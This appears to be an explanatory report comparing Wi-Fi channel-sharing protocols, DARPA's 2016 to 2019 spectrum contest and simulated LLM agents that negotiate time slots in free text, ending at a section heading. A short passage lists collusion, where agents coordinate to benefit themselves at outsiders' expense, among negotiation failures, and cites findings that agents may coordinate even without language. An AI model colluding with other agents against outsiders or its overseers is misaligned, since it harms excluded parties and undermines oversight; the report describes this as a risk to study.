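# Negotiating shared-resource schedules in natural language: LLM agents compared with fixed protocols

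## How devices share a channel by fixed rules, structured messages or free text

When several parties share a resource such as a radio channel, a road junction or a pool of computing capacity, they get in each other's way if they all use it at once. They therefore need a schedule that assigns them time slots, bandwidth or turns. Engineers usually provide one through a fixed protocol, a predefined rule that determines who may use the resource and leaves nothing to negotiate at run time. Since 2025, researchers have also tried dialogue-based coordination, which puts an LLM agent on each device. The agent is a program in which a large language model reads a description of the device's situation and chooses its messages and actions. The agents agree on a schedule by exchanging free text before they act.

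Whether that is worth the trouble depends on how the fixed protocol fails. Wi-Fi is a good test case because its rules are public and researchers have measured where they fail.

### Why neighbouring transmitters interfere

An access point is the Wi-Fi device that serves nearby phones and laptops. In a block of flats, many access points compete for a few channels. When two transmit on the same channel at the same time, a phone's antenna picks up the sum of both signals. The phone can still recover the signal meant for it if that signal is much stronger than the other signal and the background noise combined. Otherwise, the packet fails, and the neighbour's packet may fail too. *Towards Ultra-High Reliability in Wi-Fi 8* (2026) identifies this interference between neighbouring networks as the main limit on Wi-Fi performance.

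A device on a cable can detect a collision while it is sending, and stop. Wi-Fi devices have to avoid collisions beforehand, because a radio generally can't detect other signals over its own while it is sending.

### Listening, taking turns and sending at once

The standard method is carrier-sense multiple access with collision avoidance, or CSMA/CA:

1. A device with a packet to send first measures whether the channel is busy.
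2. If it is busy, the device waits. Other devices may be waiting too, and they would all start at the same moment once the channel clears.
3. To prevent that, each draws a random number and counts down from it in steps of a few microseconds, pausing whenever someone else transmits. This is the random back-off.
4. The device that reaches zero first sends its whole packet.
5. If no acknowledgement comes back, the sender assumes a collision, draws from a wider range of numbers and tries again.

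The devices exchange no plans at all. The price is the time they spend counting down, plus the occasional tie.

By default, a Wi-Fi device treats the channel as busy when it receives a signal of −82 dBm or more (an increase of 10 dB means ten times the power). Because the sender takes this measurement at its own location, it can misjudge whether transmissions will collide at the receiver. Transmissions from two access points that are out of range of each other can still collide at a phone between them, which engineers call the hidden-terminal problem. In the opposite case, the exposed-terminal problem, an access point detects its neighbour and stays silent although its own transmission would not have caused interference. An access point between two others may get almost no chance to transmit, because one or other of its neighbours is nearly always sending.

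Time division prevents collisions by having devices take turns. However, somebody has to decide the order, and a slot is wasted when the device assigned to it has nothing to send. *A Tutorial on IEEE 802.11bn Multi-AP Coordination for Wi-Fi 8* (Wilhelmi, Bellalta and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of three access points in range of each other with randomly arriving traffic, in which time division lowered total throughput compared with plain random back-off because of these wasted slots.

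Spatial reuse goes the other way. Devices transmit at the same time because they are far enough apart for both signals to get through. Wi-Fi 6 does this with a preset sensitivity threshold, which Wilhelmi, Barrachina-Muñoz and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Reuse in IEEE 802.11ax WLANs*, explain in detail. Each network stamps its transmissions with a number from 1 to 63, its "colour". An access point that detects its own colour applies the usual −82 dBm. For a foreign colour it may apply a higher threshold, up to −62 dBm, and so ignore signals as much as a hundred times stronger. In return it must transmit more quietly:

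maximum power = reference power − (chosen threshold + 82)

With a reference power of 21 dBm, a threshold of −78 dBm allows a transmit power of up to 17 dBm, while a threshold of −62 dBm allows only 1 dBm. The standard sets these limits but gives no method for choosing a threshold within them.

An access point that raises its threshold can help its neighbour more than itself. In the 2019 tutorial, Wilhelmi and colleagues modelled two access points, A and B, two metres apart, each serving a device on its far side. When only A raised its threshold enough to transmit while B was transmitting, B benefited most, because A's reduced power made the channel appear idle to B, which kept transmitting at full power. Total throughput improved further when both access points applied the rule.

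### Two access points and five slots

A small example shows why no single rule is best. Its set-up comes from *Learning Multi-Access Point Coordination in Agentic AI Wi-Fi with Large Language Models* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025), in which access points agree on time slots in conversation. Two access points, A and B, always have packets waiting. Each 400-microsecond round has five equal slots. For every slot, each access point chooses to transmit (1) or stay silent (0), so A's schedule is a string such as 10101.

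Normalized throughput is the share of time spent on successful transmissions, summed over all access points. Here it is the number of successful packets divided by five. Suppose two simultaneous packets always both arrive if the access points are far apart, and always both fail if they are close.

| Schedule | Far apart | Close together |
|---|---|---|
| Turns: A sends 10101, B sends 01010 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
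| Both send 11111 | 2.0 | 0 |
| One slot in common: A sends 11100, B sends 00111 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Taking turns is safe but yields at most 1.0. Sending at the same time either doubles that or loses every transmission. The right choice depends on a fact about the site that whoever wrote the rule may have had no access to.

Knowing whether the two access points are far enough apart to send simultaneously helps most where conditions vary from site to site. Suppose they are far enough apart in a share *p* of all homes. One schedule fixed for every home averages 1 with turn-taking and 2*p* with simultaneous sending, so simultaneous sending is the better preset only when *p* is above one half. A pair that could detect which case it was in would average 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. At *p* = 0.5, that is 1.5, against 1.0 for either preset. The advantage disappears as *p* approaches 0 or 1, because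 one preset is then right almost everywhere.

"Far" and "close" are slightly misleading shorthand, because the distance between access points didn't change in the 2026 simulations by Wilhelmi and colleagues. They kept two access points two metres apart in adjacent flats and moved only the client devices. When the clients were on the outer sides, coordinated simultaneous sending beat random back-off, and its advantage grew with traffic. When each client was within reach of the other flat's access point, back-off did better. At the highest load, each network's throughput was about 55 Mb/s under back-off and about 35 Mb/s with simultaneous sending. Sending together got the access points onto the channel almost at once in both layouts, but in the second layout many of the packets failed.

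A pair of access points can also find out whether interference is heavy by both sending in slot 1. If both packets arrive, they keep sending together. If not, they take turns for the other four slots. When interference is heavy, this test wastes one slot, which gives 0.8 in that round and 1.0 afterwards. The test requires a plan made in advance and a one-bit report of each result, but no conversation, so dialogue should be credited with adapting only if it does better than simple methods like this one.

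### Fixed rule, structured message or free text

CSMA/CA and the preset threshold are fixed rules. Each device applies them using its own measurements, and no device proposes anything to another.

Devices can instead negotiate in structured messages, which have predefined fields, such as a channel number or a price, that ordinary code can read. Wi-Fi 8 works this way, according to Wilhelmi and colleagues' description of a 2026 draft of the standard. An access point first queries its neighbours for the forms of coordination they support, then sends a request to negotiate one or more of them. The neighbour can accept, reject with a reason code, or propose different parameters, and either side can later change or end the agreement. Under an agreement to share time, the access point that wins the channel polls its partners, which accept or decline a portion of the time, and then triggers each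 in turn. A partner that finishes early can return its remaining time. Under an agreement to send simultaneously, the access point that wins the channel limits its partner's transmit power.

These messages are short and hard to misread, but they carry only the information the committee provided for. For example, a six-bit field gives the lowest power at which a partner will still take part. The framework includes no exchange of the interference measurements needed to pick a sensible power, so the access points have to get those by other means. The winner also has to divide up its time without information about how much traffic its partner has waiting.

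Structured negotiation between programs is much older than Wi-Fi 8. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) traces it to KQML, a language from the early 1990s with standard operations such as "ask" and "tell", and to its successor FIPA ACL, which has formal fields for sender, receiver and content.

Free text lets devices send messages that no designer foresaw. An access point could write, "I'll take slots 1 and 3. If your phone keeps losing packets when we overlap in slot 5, keep that slot and I'll use 2 next round." A structured format could express this only if a designer had thought of conditional offers and added fields for them. Ordinary code cannot interpret arbitrary sentences like these, so an LLM agent reads the message alongside its own record of past collisions, decides on a schedule and writes a reply. In Fan and colleagues'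 design, a proposal can include the sender's intended schedule, conditional suggestions and questions. The receiving agent may accept it, reject it or make a counter-proposal.

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) identifies two drawbacks of natural language for communication between agents. Running a language model takes far more computation than calling a comparable conventional program, and natural language is ambiguous. A request for "the temperature" may mean Celsius to one agent and Fahrenheit to another. The paper proposes using structured routines for frequent exchanges and natural language for rare ones, including the negotiation of new routines. *Beyond tokens* (2026) adds that models produce text that is fluent rather than dense, so much of a message is padding, but it says natural language has the decisive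 advantage that people can read it. Delay is also a problem for radio, because a language model takes far longer to answer than a 400-microsecond round lasts.

In practice, protocols often combine structured messages with free text. Sander and colleagues classified nine current protocols for LLM agents, and every one that connects agents to each other carries both text and structured data. Agents that can send free text don't necessarily use it to bargain. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), agents used it mainly to announce their intentions, ask for help and assign actions, with little back-and-forth. Many such messages would fit into a structured message with a few fields.

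### Changing one thing at a time

Replacing CSMA/CA with a dialogue between LLM agents changes several things at once. The devices exchange information before they transmit, and they do it in sentences. A language model makes the decisions, often with a memory of earlier rounds, which CSMA/CA lacks. Any of these changes could explain a rise in throughput. Fan and colleagues' system differs from its Wi-Fi 6 baseline in all of these respects.

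Measuring the effect of communication requires running the same agents with and without messages. Measuring the effect of natural language requires having the same agents exchange the same content in sentences and in structured fields. The model's effect can be measured only by comparing it with hand-written code that uses the same fields.

Most experiments of this kind are outside radio. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) compares free-form, semi-structured and fully structured messages between agents that answer questions together, while keeping the task, team, roles and scoring the same. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) puts LLM agents through four standard games with natural language, with bare numbers and with no communication. The form of communication made a visible difference in the games where coordination mattered, but according to the study, removing language may not be enough to stop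 agents from coordinating. In radio, *LLM-Assisted Alpha-Fairness for 6 GHz Wi-Fi/NR-U Coexistence* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) has either a hand-written rule or a language model set the policy for a band that Wi-Fi shares with 5G, and the same optimizer carries it out. This isolates the model's contribution but does not test dialogue, because the model has no other agent to talk to.

### Shared interests and conflicting ones

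Neither of the two access points that are close together gains from a collision, but their interests conflict over how to divide the five slots, because one must get three and the other two. Normalized throughput, the figure that most radio studies report, is 1.0 whichever access point gets the extra slot, so it does not reflect this conflict.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to align their actions, from conflict, where agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for the rest. Talk should work very differently on the two problems. When agents share a goal, it can be enough for one to announce what it will do and the others to fit in around it, since the speaker has no reason to lie and the listeners have no reason to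 deviate.

Without such an announcement, a common goal does not ensure that agents coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, which require drivers to move to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian conventions, which require moving to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies.

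An announcement helps much less in allocating the fifth slot. Each access point does better by claiming that its traffic is urgent, whether or not it is, so these claims are unreliable. A company that runs both access points can remove the conflict by configuring them to maximize the total, but the conflict remains if they belong to neighbours.

Any deal the two access points reach is usually a non-binding agreement, which holds only if both choose to keep it. For example, an access point that has conceded slot 5 can still transmit in it.

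Negotiation over a schedule can fail in several ways. In a deadlock, each agent waits for something another holds, so none can proceed. In a broken agreement, at least one agent violates the schedule it agreed to. In collusion, some agents coordinate in a way that benefits them at the expense of outsiders or the system's intended goal.

When some devices agree to share a channel, they can unintentionally disadvantage those outside the agreement. In 2026 simulations by Wilhelmi and colleagues, two of three access points agreed to share their time. Their waiting time for the channel fell by 55%, while the third's rose by more than 130%. The Wi-Fi 8 draft has fairness rules meant to limit this effect, including a cap on the time an access point may pass to its partners.

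## Radios that negotiated in a fixed machine language: DARPA's 2016 to 2019 contest

Radios built by rival teams coordinated their use of spectrum years before anyone put an LLM agent on an access point. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, opened the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, a three-year contest for radio networks that share a band without a human planner. Thirty teams from five countries entered, and DARPA awarded more than $17 million in prizes (Coleman, McKeever and colleagues, 2019, *Overview of the Colosseum*). The networks exchanged only structured messages, so the contest gives some idea of how well radios can coordinate without natural language.

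DARPA wanted an alternative to static allocation, in which a regulator gives each user a fixed slice of spectrum, whether or not the user has anything to send.

### Rival networks that could not decode each other

Each team designed its own network, including the signal format, turn-taking rules and decision-making code, and did not disclose its design to the others. In *DARPA SC2 Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*, a talk from one of the laboratories that wrote the contest's test scenarios, Kurien (2018) calls the problem "coordination without co-design".

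Listening before sending, as CSMA/CA does, works poorly when radios use different protocols. *Non-Uniform Time-Step Deep Q-Network for Carrier-Sense Multiple Access* (Yu, Liew and Wang, 2019) gives an example with one Wi-Fi device and one device that transmits in fixed time slots. The Wi-Fi device finds the channel idle and starts sending a packet. A moment later the other device's slot begins, and it transmits even though the channel is busy, so the packets collide.

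Matches ran on DARPA's radio emulator, a facility with 128 programmable radios. The radios' signals passed through a machine that imitated distance, obstacles and movement, so organisers could simulate a city street or a wildfire. In the contest's last two years, a full match had five teams of ten radios each. One radio on each team was its gateway, and a wired collaboration network, separate from the shared band, linked the gateways.

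### What the messages contained

The gateways used a common format, the CIRN Interaction Language (CIL). A CIRN, or collaborative intelligent radio network, was DARPA's term for one team's set of radios. Each gateway received everything the others published. Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues, in *SC2 CIL*, explain the format's most important message, which announces a "spectrum voxel", a block of frequency and time that a network intends to use. The message gives the band and the start and end times, or the fraction of time the network will be transmitting. It can also give each transmitter's position and power, so that a distant network can work out whether it can safely use the same block.

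A gateway could also request channels, although requesting differed little from announcing. Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), the final report of the team Zylinium, calls the announced blocks "voxel requests". Zylinium's software used these blocks to predict how much power each of its ten radios would receive from each of the 40 rival radios, added up the results for every channel and chose the quietest channels.

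Performance reports gave the number of traffic targets a team was meeting and the number it needed to meet. Older radio systems that the contestants had to protect, such as a radar, reported how much interference they were receiving. Zylinium's software found the repeating pattern in the radar's reports, inferred when the radar would next be active and kept the team's radios silent at those times. When five copies of Zylinium's network shared the hardest radar scenario, all five met their targets.

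The organisers checked some of the teams' reports. In one qualifying run, Zylinium's announced and actual spectrum use differed by 17% on one measure (the limit was 39%) and 5% on another (the limit was 17%). The checks did not catch every error, and Zylinium's software capped all distances at five kilometres because some teams reported wrong positions.

### A score that depended on the weakest team

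DARPA scored every second of a match. Each team had to deliver a list of data flows, such as voice calls, video and files, each with a points value and a required speed or deadline. A flow earned points only after the team had met its requirements for several seconds in a row, which favoured steady service.

The scoring rule then tied the teams together. If *s*ᵢ is the number of points team *i* earns in a given second, then

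- team *i* scores *s*ᵢ if every team has reached its threshold;
- otherwise, every team scores the lowest *s* in the match.

Suppose the threshold is 10 and five teams earn 18, 14, 12, 11 and 6 points. All five score 6, because the weakest team is below the threshold. If the leader gives up some channels and drops from 18 to 15, but this lets the weakest team rise to 10, the leader scores 15 instead of 6. Once every team has reached the threshold, a team gains nothing by helping a rival further.

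In the talk *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing*, Shea (2020), a co-leader of the winning team, GatorWings, calls this a mixed cooperative and competitive game. In the last round of the 2019 final, the message format stayed the same, but teams lost most of their incentive to be considerate. Until then, the teams with the lowest total scores across matches were eliminated, so a match in which everyone did badly hurt all five participants. In the last round, the five remaining teams played in every match, and only their rank in each match counted. Embedded Intelligence Research points out that a team that jammed all the others would at worst force a draw.

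### The evidence against static allocation

The clearest comparison dates from December 2018. Hill (2018), in *Jammers, wildfires and malls*, reports that each team first set a baseline by playing alongside four other teams with a fixed 5 MHz slice. The organisers then removed the boundaries. To win a prize, a team had to beat its own baseline and leave enough room for the other four to beat theirs. Six of the eight teams that reached this stage succeeded. Because each had five attempts, the result shows that flexible sharing can make all five networks better off, but not how often it does.

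Paul Tilghman, who ran the contest for DARPA, said the radios outperformed human spectrum managers by 50%, according to AFCEA's *AI Lays the Foundation for 5G Spectrum Sharing*. If he meant the test that Hill describes, the radios were compared with a fixed division of the band, not with a person revising a plan during the match. RCR Wireless' *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* reports a larger figure from the 2019 final, 3.5 times as many signals as static or coarse sharing allows, but gives no baseline for it.

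GatorWings, from the University of Florida, won that final and $2 million after narrowly escaping elimination twice. It finished one point ahead of MarmotE, a team of current and former Vanderbilt University researchers. A MarmotE member quoted in Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt team wins $1M in DARPA Spectrum Challenge finale* (2019) was surprised at how few matches the last round had and how much depended on the last match. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that the winner's method was better than the runner-up's.

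None of these results isolates the effect of the CIL messages, because a network can outperform one confined to a fixed slice of spectrum just by listening for idle spectrum and using it. Stojadinovic and colleagues note that DARPA never measured what CIL contributed, because teams could not switch it off and replay a match against the same rivals.

They therefore ran a much simpler test with real radios. Each pair of radios, a sender and a receiver, chose one of 32 channels at random in every time slot. In half of the runs, the pairs learned beforehand, through announcements, which pairs had chosen the same channel. A pair that shared its channel with *N* others then transmitted with probability 1/(*N* + 1). The announcements raised throughput by about 5% of the theoretical maximum with 8 pairs and by more than 12% with 40.

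Basic probability gives nearly the same figures. With 8 pairs, the chance that none of the other seven picks a given pair's channel is (31/32)⁷, or about 80%. The back-off rule raises expected throughput to about 85%, while a schedule without clashes would reach 100%. With 40 pairs, the rule raises it from about 29% to 43%, and the maximum is 80% because only 32 pairs can send at once. In both cases, the announcements closed roughly a quarter of the gap to a schedule without clashes. To close the rest, pairs would have had to respond to the announcements by moving to free channels, which the test did not let them do.

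Zylinium came closer to running a test under contest conditions. Late in the second year, it switched off the part of its software that used other teams' messages. The group scored far better with that part on than with spectrum sensing alone. Zylinium's report shows this in a single plot but doesn't give a number.

### How the leading teams decided

GatorWings used hand-written rules to set how many channels its network would occupy. Bowyer, Greene and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Cooperative/Competitive Dynamic Spectrum Access*, list the rules for a match against two rivals:

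| Reported scores | Response |
|---|---|
| Both rivals below the threshold and far behind GatorWings | Cut the number of channels sharply, in proportion to the lead over the better rival |
| One rival above the threshold, the other far below | Keep the number, but avoid the weaker rival's channels |
| At least one rival below, but all close to the threshold | Add one channel |
| All above, and no rival ahead of GatorWings | Add one channel |
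| All above, and a rival ahead | Add channels quickly, in proportion to the gap |

The team also trained a program by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the scores its choices earn. It compared this program with the hand-written rules in ten pairs of matches against the same rivals. The rules did better in four pairs, the trained program did better in one, and the two did about equally well in five. The comparison is rough because the teams' positions could differ between the two matches of a pair.

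In its announcement of the result, DARPA (2019) credits GatorWings' win to reinforcement learning. But according to Shea, rivals changed their strategies so fast in the last weeks that the trained program couldn't keep up, and the team went back to its hand-written rules.

Zylinium's software had a polite mode and an aggressive one. In the polite mode, it used only as much spectrum as its traffic needed. Once the weakest team's reported score passed 75% of the threshold, the software took much more spectrum and began ignoring requests from teams above the threshold. If the weakest team's score slipped back, the software became less aggressive step by step. If Zylinium itself was last, it went straight to its most aggressive setting. In one match recorded in Zylinium's report, the software jumped between using 7 and 17 MHz of a 20 MHz band as the weakest team's score rose and fell.

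The team finished third. In its report, it attributed this mainly to realising too late how aggressive its competitors would be, and said its design was poorly suited to that kind of contest.

Software can also count a rival's losses directly. Kurien describes a practice opponent that gave each slot a penalty equal to the fraction of its own packets lost plus half the fraction of its rivals' packets lost, then computed the assignment of its links to slots with the lowest total penalty.

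According to GatorWings' and Zylinium's own papers, the gateway in each team's network collected information from its teammates and decided which channels they could use. The contest's set-up gave the gateway this role, and it had no authority over rival teams. Some descriptions of the contest, including Boyarski and Leshem's (2021) *Medium Access Control protocol for Collaborative Spectrum Learning in Wireless Networks*, say instead that these leading teams relied on leader election, a procedure by which devices of equal standing choose one to decide for all. Spectrum Collaboration Challenge's *Phase 3 SC2 CIL Project* says that teams could build elections or votes on top of CIL messages, but CIL itself provided neither.

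A leader makes good schedules easier to find, because one device has all the measurements and can solve the whole problem at once. But Boyarski and Leshem point out that collecting the measurements takes up capacity, and that the network is disrupted if the leader moves out of range or someone jams it.

### What the vocabulary left out

Much of the interaction in these matches consisted of a gateway publishing its plans and results and each rival's software deciding alone how to respond. The teams' accounts don't describe anyone making an offer that another team accepts or rejects, which access points can do under the Wi-Fi 8 draft. This loose negotiation was still enough to beat fixed slices without natural language, but engineers had to agree beforehand on what a "voxel" was, how to count a met target and when a team had to report its true score.

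The messages the teams describe have no place for a diagnosis or for a conditional offer, such as "leave the top 5 MHz free until our video has finished, and we'll stay out of your half afterwards". A performance report shows that a network is performing poorly, but not which of its links is failing or whose signal is responsible. This matters because interference is often one-sided. Kurien notes that when two networks collide, one may lose far more than the other. Bowyer and colleagues list a related weakness in their rules, which could not allow for some teams tolerating interference better than others.

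Engineers could add fields for most of this. The CIL project had a scope broad enough to include a currency for buying spectrum access. But extra fields would not make a report true. Teams above the threshold could report the threshold instead of their real score, so rivals had to guess how much spectrum they could take. In one of GatorWings' matches, both rivals reported high scores while doing badly, and the hand-written rules responded by claiming more channels. False reports in natural language could have had the same effect.

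A fixed vocabulary is also easy to reuse. Caicedo Bastidas, Kadota and colleagues later built a test framework for spectrum sharing on CIL. But the teams and DARPA had to revise CIL together during the contest, as they learned what their radios needed to exchange. Marro and colleagues propose that language models do this work instead, by negotiating new message routines among themselves.

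## Wi-Fi access points that agree on time slots in conversation

The rival gateways in DARPA's contest could exchange only what the designers of CIL had foreseen. In November 2025, Fan and colleagues at Southeast University in Nanjing and the equipment maker Huawei described simulated Wi-Fi access points without that restriction, which agree on who transmits when by writing to each other in ordinary sentences. This is the central radio experiment on dialogue-based coordination, and it includes runs in which the agents could not exchange messages.

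The simulations had two or three access points at random positions. Each had one client device and always had data waiting to send. An LLM agent ran each access point, using either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, general-purpose models that newer ones have since overtaken. Neither model had extra training for radio, and the agents relied on their instructions, a few worked examples and the results of their own transmissions.

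### One round, step by step

The access points first compete for the channel through ordinary CSMA/CA. The winner becomes the lead access point, and the group then proceeds as follows:

1. The lead polls its neighbours. Those that acknowledge the poll form the group.
2. The lead's agent reads the record of earlier rounds, picks its own schedule for the next five slots, such as 10101, and writes a message proposing how the group should proceed.
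3. Each neighbour's agent reads the message alongside its own record and picks its own five slots. It does not have to follow the proposal.
4. All access points transmit as they have chosen, one packet per 80-microsecond slot.
5. Each agent calls a small program that fetches the results and turns them into text. The neighbours report theirs to the lead.
6. Each agent scores the round and writes itself a short analysis of what worked, which Fan and colleagues call reflection. The group then returns to step 2, without competing for the channel again.

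The score rewards simultaneous packets that all arrive and penalises collisions and empty slots. Because every agent uses the same score, the experiment tests coordination towards a common goal. It does not show how neighbours would behave if each wanted the larger share.

The round has no step for a reply before transmission, so a counter-proposal would have to wait for the report or a later round. Fan and colleagues do not say how many counter-proposals the agents made. Within a single round, the procedure is closer to an announcement than to bargaining, because the lead publishes a plan and each neighbour decides alone how to respond, much as the gateways did with CIL.

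### What the agents remember

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the surrounding software has to put any history into its prompt. Fan and colleagues gave each agent two memory stores.

The short-term memory holds the last five rounds, including who transmitted in which slots and what arrived. It keeps an agent from repeating a mistake it has just made and helps it tell chance losses from steady interference. Signal strength fluctuates from packet to packet, so one lost packet is weak evidence of interference. Losses in several of the last five rounds, always when the same neighbour was transmitting, point to steady interference from that neighbour.

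The long-term memory holds up to ten worked examples, each with a description of the situation, the schedule chosen, the reasoning behind it and its score. Before each decision, the software compares the current situation with the stored ones and copies the closest matches into the prompt. After the round, it adds the new example if no stored example is similar. Otherwise, it keeps the new example only if it scored higher than the worst of the similar ones.

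Fan and colleagues filled this store in advance with hand-written examples of good practice in typical situations, so the agents did not have to discover turn-taking or simultaneous sending from scratch. *Large Language Models for Wireless Communications* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system, whose agents collided several times before they reached a stable schedule. In the runs Fan and colleagues illustrate, the agents took turns from the beginning and experimented later.

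### Throughput against tuned Wi-Fi 6

Fan and colleagues compared the agents with Wi-Fi 6 spatial reuse, the preset-threshold rule. They tried many combinations of threshold and transmit power and used the best one for each layout, so the baseline did not suffer from poor settings. The results are normalized throughput:

| Layout | Tuned Wi-Fi 6 | GPT-4o agents | DeepSeek-R1 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
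| Two access points, close together | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Two access points, far apart | 1.05 | 1.85 | 1.87 |
| Three access points, close together | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Three access points, far apart | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.80 |

The agents did better in every row, by 5 to 19% when the access points were close together and by 33 to 78% when they were far apart. The table has no error bars, so differences of a few hundredths, such as 1.85 versus 1.87, mean little.

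In the close layouts, the agents' lead depends on the baseline. Plain turn-taking gives 1.0 there, as the five-slot example showed. The two GPT-4o agents matched that figure, and the other three groups fell about a tenth short.

A possible reason appears in the illustrated DeepSeek-R1 run, where the two agents moved from strict turn-taking to sharing one slot over 18 rounds in the close layout. Sharing a slot increases throughput only if each packet has a better than even chance of arriving, because a lone sender delivers one packet almost every time. Fan and colleagues interpret this experimenting as a sign that the agents could adapt if interference changed. That may be right, but they report no run in which interference changes midway, and in a fixed layout the experimenting only reduces throughput.

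The agents' main advantage is that they find out which layout they are in. If half of all homes resembled the close two-access-point layout and half the far one, GPT-4o agents would average about 1.43 and DeepSeek-R1 agents 1.39, compared with about 0.95 for tuned Wi-Fi 6 and 1.0 for permanent turn-taking. Both agent averages are close to the 1.5 that an ideal pair would reach if it always knew its layout.

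The simple test from the five-slot example also achieves this. Both access points transmit in the first slot and take turns only if the packets fail. Under the example's idealised conditions, the test averages 1.49 over 18 rounds. On a fluctuating channel, the access points would need to repeat the test a few times and count the failures, which ordinary code can do.

### Gains from skipping back-off

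Part of the improvement over Wi-Fi comes from counting down less often, not from adapting. Under CSMA/CA, an access point counts down a back-off delay before every transmission. The agents' access points count down once, to win the channel, and then transmit round after round. When Fan and colleagues place two agent-run access points among ordinary ones, they attribute the higher throughput to "eliminating the back-off delay" and report that the ordinary access points kept transmitting normally. Any timetable the access points had agreed on in advance would save the same countdown time.

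The comparison also seems to leave out the channel time that the agents' messages would take. A normalized throughput of 1.00 means that successful packets filled the whole period, leaving no time for polls, proposals or reports, whereas the Wi-Fi 6 figure includes that protocol's overhead. If the messages for each round took up one extra 80-microsecond slot, the GPT-4o agents' throughput in the close layout would drop from 1.00 to 0.83, slightly below tuned Wi-Fi 6. In the far layout, the messages would have to take about 300 microseconds per round to erase the agents' lead. These estimates exclude the time the models need to compose an answer, which Fan and colleagues do not report.

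### Where the messages mattered

To see what each component contributed, Fan and colleagues removed one at a time and ran the two-access-point layouts again:

| Version | Close together | Far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| No negotiation between agents | 0.4 | 1.70 |
| No reflection | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No short-term memory | 0.71 | 1.81 |
| No long-term memory | 0.66 | 1.75 |

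Without negotiation, throughput fell by 60% in the close layout but by only 8% in the far one. The loss was smaller in the far layout because each access point does best there by transmitting in all five slots, whatever the other does. An agent can learn this alone by transmitting more often and checking whether its packets arrive.

When two access points are close together, the best schedule for one depends on the schedule of the other. Sending 10101 works if the neighbour sends 01010 but fails badly if the neighbour also sends 10101. At least one of them has to leave slots free, and an agent can't tell from its own past results which slots its neighbour is about to leave. Two copies of the same model with similar histories may also keep choosing the same slots. One announcement by the lead solves the problem, because the neighbour can then take the remaining slots.

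The 0.4 shows how badly these agents did when isolated, which is not the same as how well access points can do without talking. If two access points each transmit in a given slot with probability *q*, and overlapping packets always fail, their expected throughput is

2*q*(1 − *q*)

Two access points that each decide whether to transmit by tossing a fair coin would reach 0.5, so the isolated agents did worse than chance. They did about as well as two access points that each transmit at random in 72% of slots. Tuned Wi-Fi 6, which also needs no messages, reached 0.84 in the same layout because its devices listen before transmitting. The test therefore exaggerates the value of conversation if it is read as a comparison with the best method that works without messages.

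Isolating an agent also removes information, because the agent then has only its own performance history and receives neither its neighbours' reports nor the proposed schedules. The lead's schedule would fit in five bits, and so would a neighbour's list of which packets arrived. Running the same agents with those ten bits in place of sentences would show what the language contributed, but Fan and colleagues did not try this.

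Reflection had the opposite pattern. Removing it changed nothing in the close layout but cut throughput in the far one from 1.85 to 1.00. Without reflection, agents stopped exploring once they found that turn-taking worked. So in the far layout, where the system gained most over Wi-Fi 6, an agent's private analysis of its results mattered far more than what it exchanged with its neighbour.

Removing either memory hurt performance more in the close layout. Without short-term memory, agents there kept trying to transmit at the same time even after repeated collisions. The result for long-term memory is harder to interpret, because removing it takes away the hand-written examples as well as whatever the agents had learned. A run that kept the hand-written examples but saved nothing new would separate the two effects.

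### The coordination that Wi-Fi 8 already provides

Fan and colleagues present their agents as an alternative to the rigid coordination rules planned for Wi-Fi 8, but they compared them with the older method in Wi-Fi 6, which is a fairly weak baseline. Wojnar, Ciężobka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coordinated Spatial Reuse Scheduling With Machine Learning in IEEE 802.11 MAPC Networks* that the older method requires only the access point that joins in later to reduce its power, and that it does not help client devices near the boundary between two networks. They add that it is not widely used for this reason.

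The Wi-Fi 8 draft supports both strategies that the agents switch between, turn-taking and simultaneous sending. For simultaneous sending, the access point that wins the channel invites its partner, the partner responds, and a short trigger message sets the duration and power limits just before both transmit. The partner doesn't have to count down first, so Wi-Fi 8 would avoid some of the back-off time that the agents avoid.

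The draft does not specify when to use which method. Wilhelmi and colleagues note that it also leaves the calculation of transmit power to the manufacturer. A fair test would therefore compare the language agents with Wi-Fi 8's messages plus a few lines of code that try simultaneous sending, keep it if the packets arrive, and otherwise share the time. Nobody has published that comparison, which would show whether agents that write sentences can beat a standard protocol with a sensible selection rule.

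The draft allows only two access points to send simultaneously, but one access point can share its time with several others through a separate agreement with each. Wilhelmi and colleagues simulated three access points in a row, in which the outer two did not interfere with each other but the middle one heard both. Ordinary back-off nearly starved the middle one. When it had time-sharing agreements with both neighbours, its throughput rose slightly and the wait for the channel fell by about 70%, to a similar level for all three. An agreement with only one neighbour lowered total throughput and did not end the starvation.

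Total throughput doesn't show this kind of problem. The GPT-4o agents' total of 2.06 in the three-access-point far layout could mean that all three transmitted about two thirds of the time, or that two transmitted constantly and the third hardly at all. Fan and colleagues do not break the figure down, and the score they describe has no term for fairness.

Wi-Fi 8 also gives access points an option that the language agents lack: an access point with several antennas can shape its signal to be strong at its own client and almost absent at the neighbour's. In an idealised simulation, Wilhelmi and colleagues found that this raised each network's throughput by about 90% over back-off, to roughly 375 Mb/s. The benefit disappeared when both clients lay in the same direction, and one network's throughput fell to zero. In favourable positions, however, two close access points can transmit at once,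 so the turn-taking limit of 1.0 is not always a physical limit, although an agreement about slots alone cannot exceed it.

### Schedulers that learn by trial

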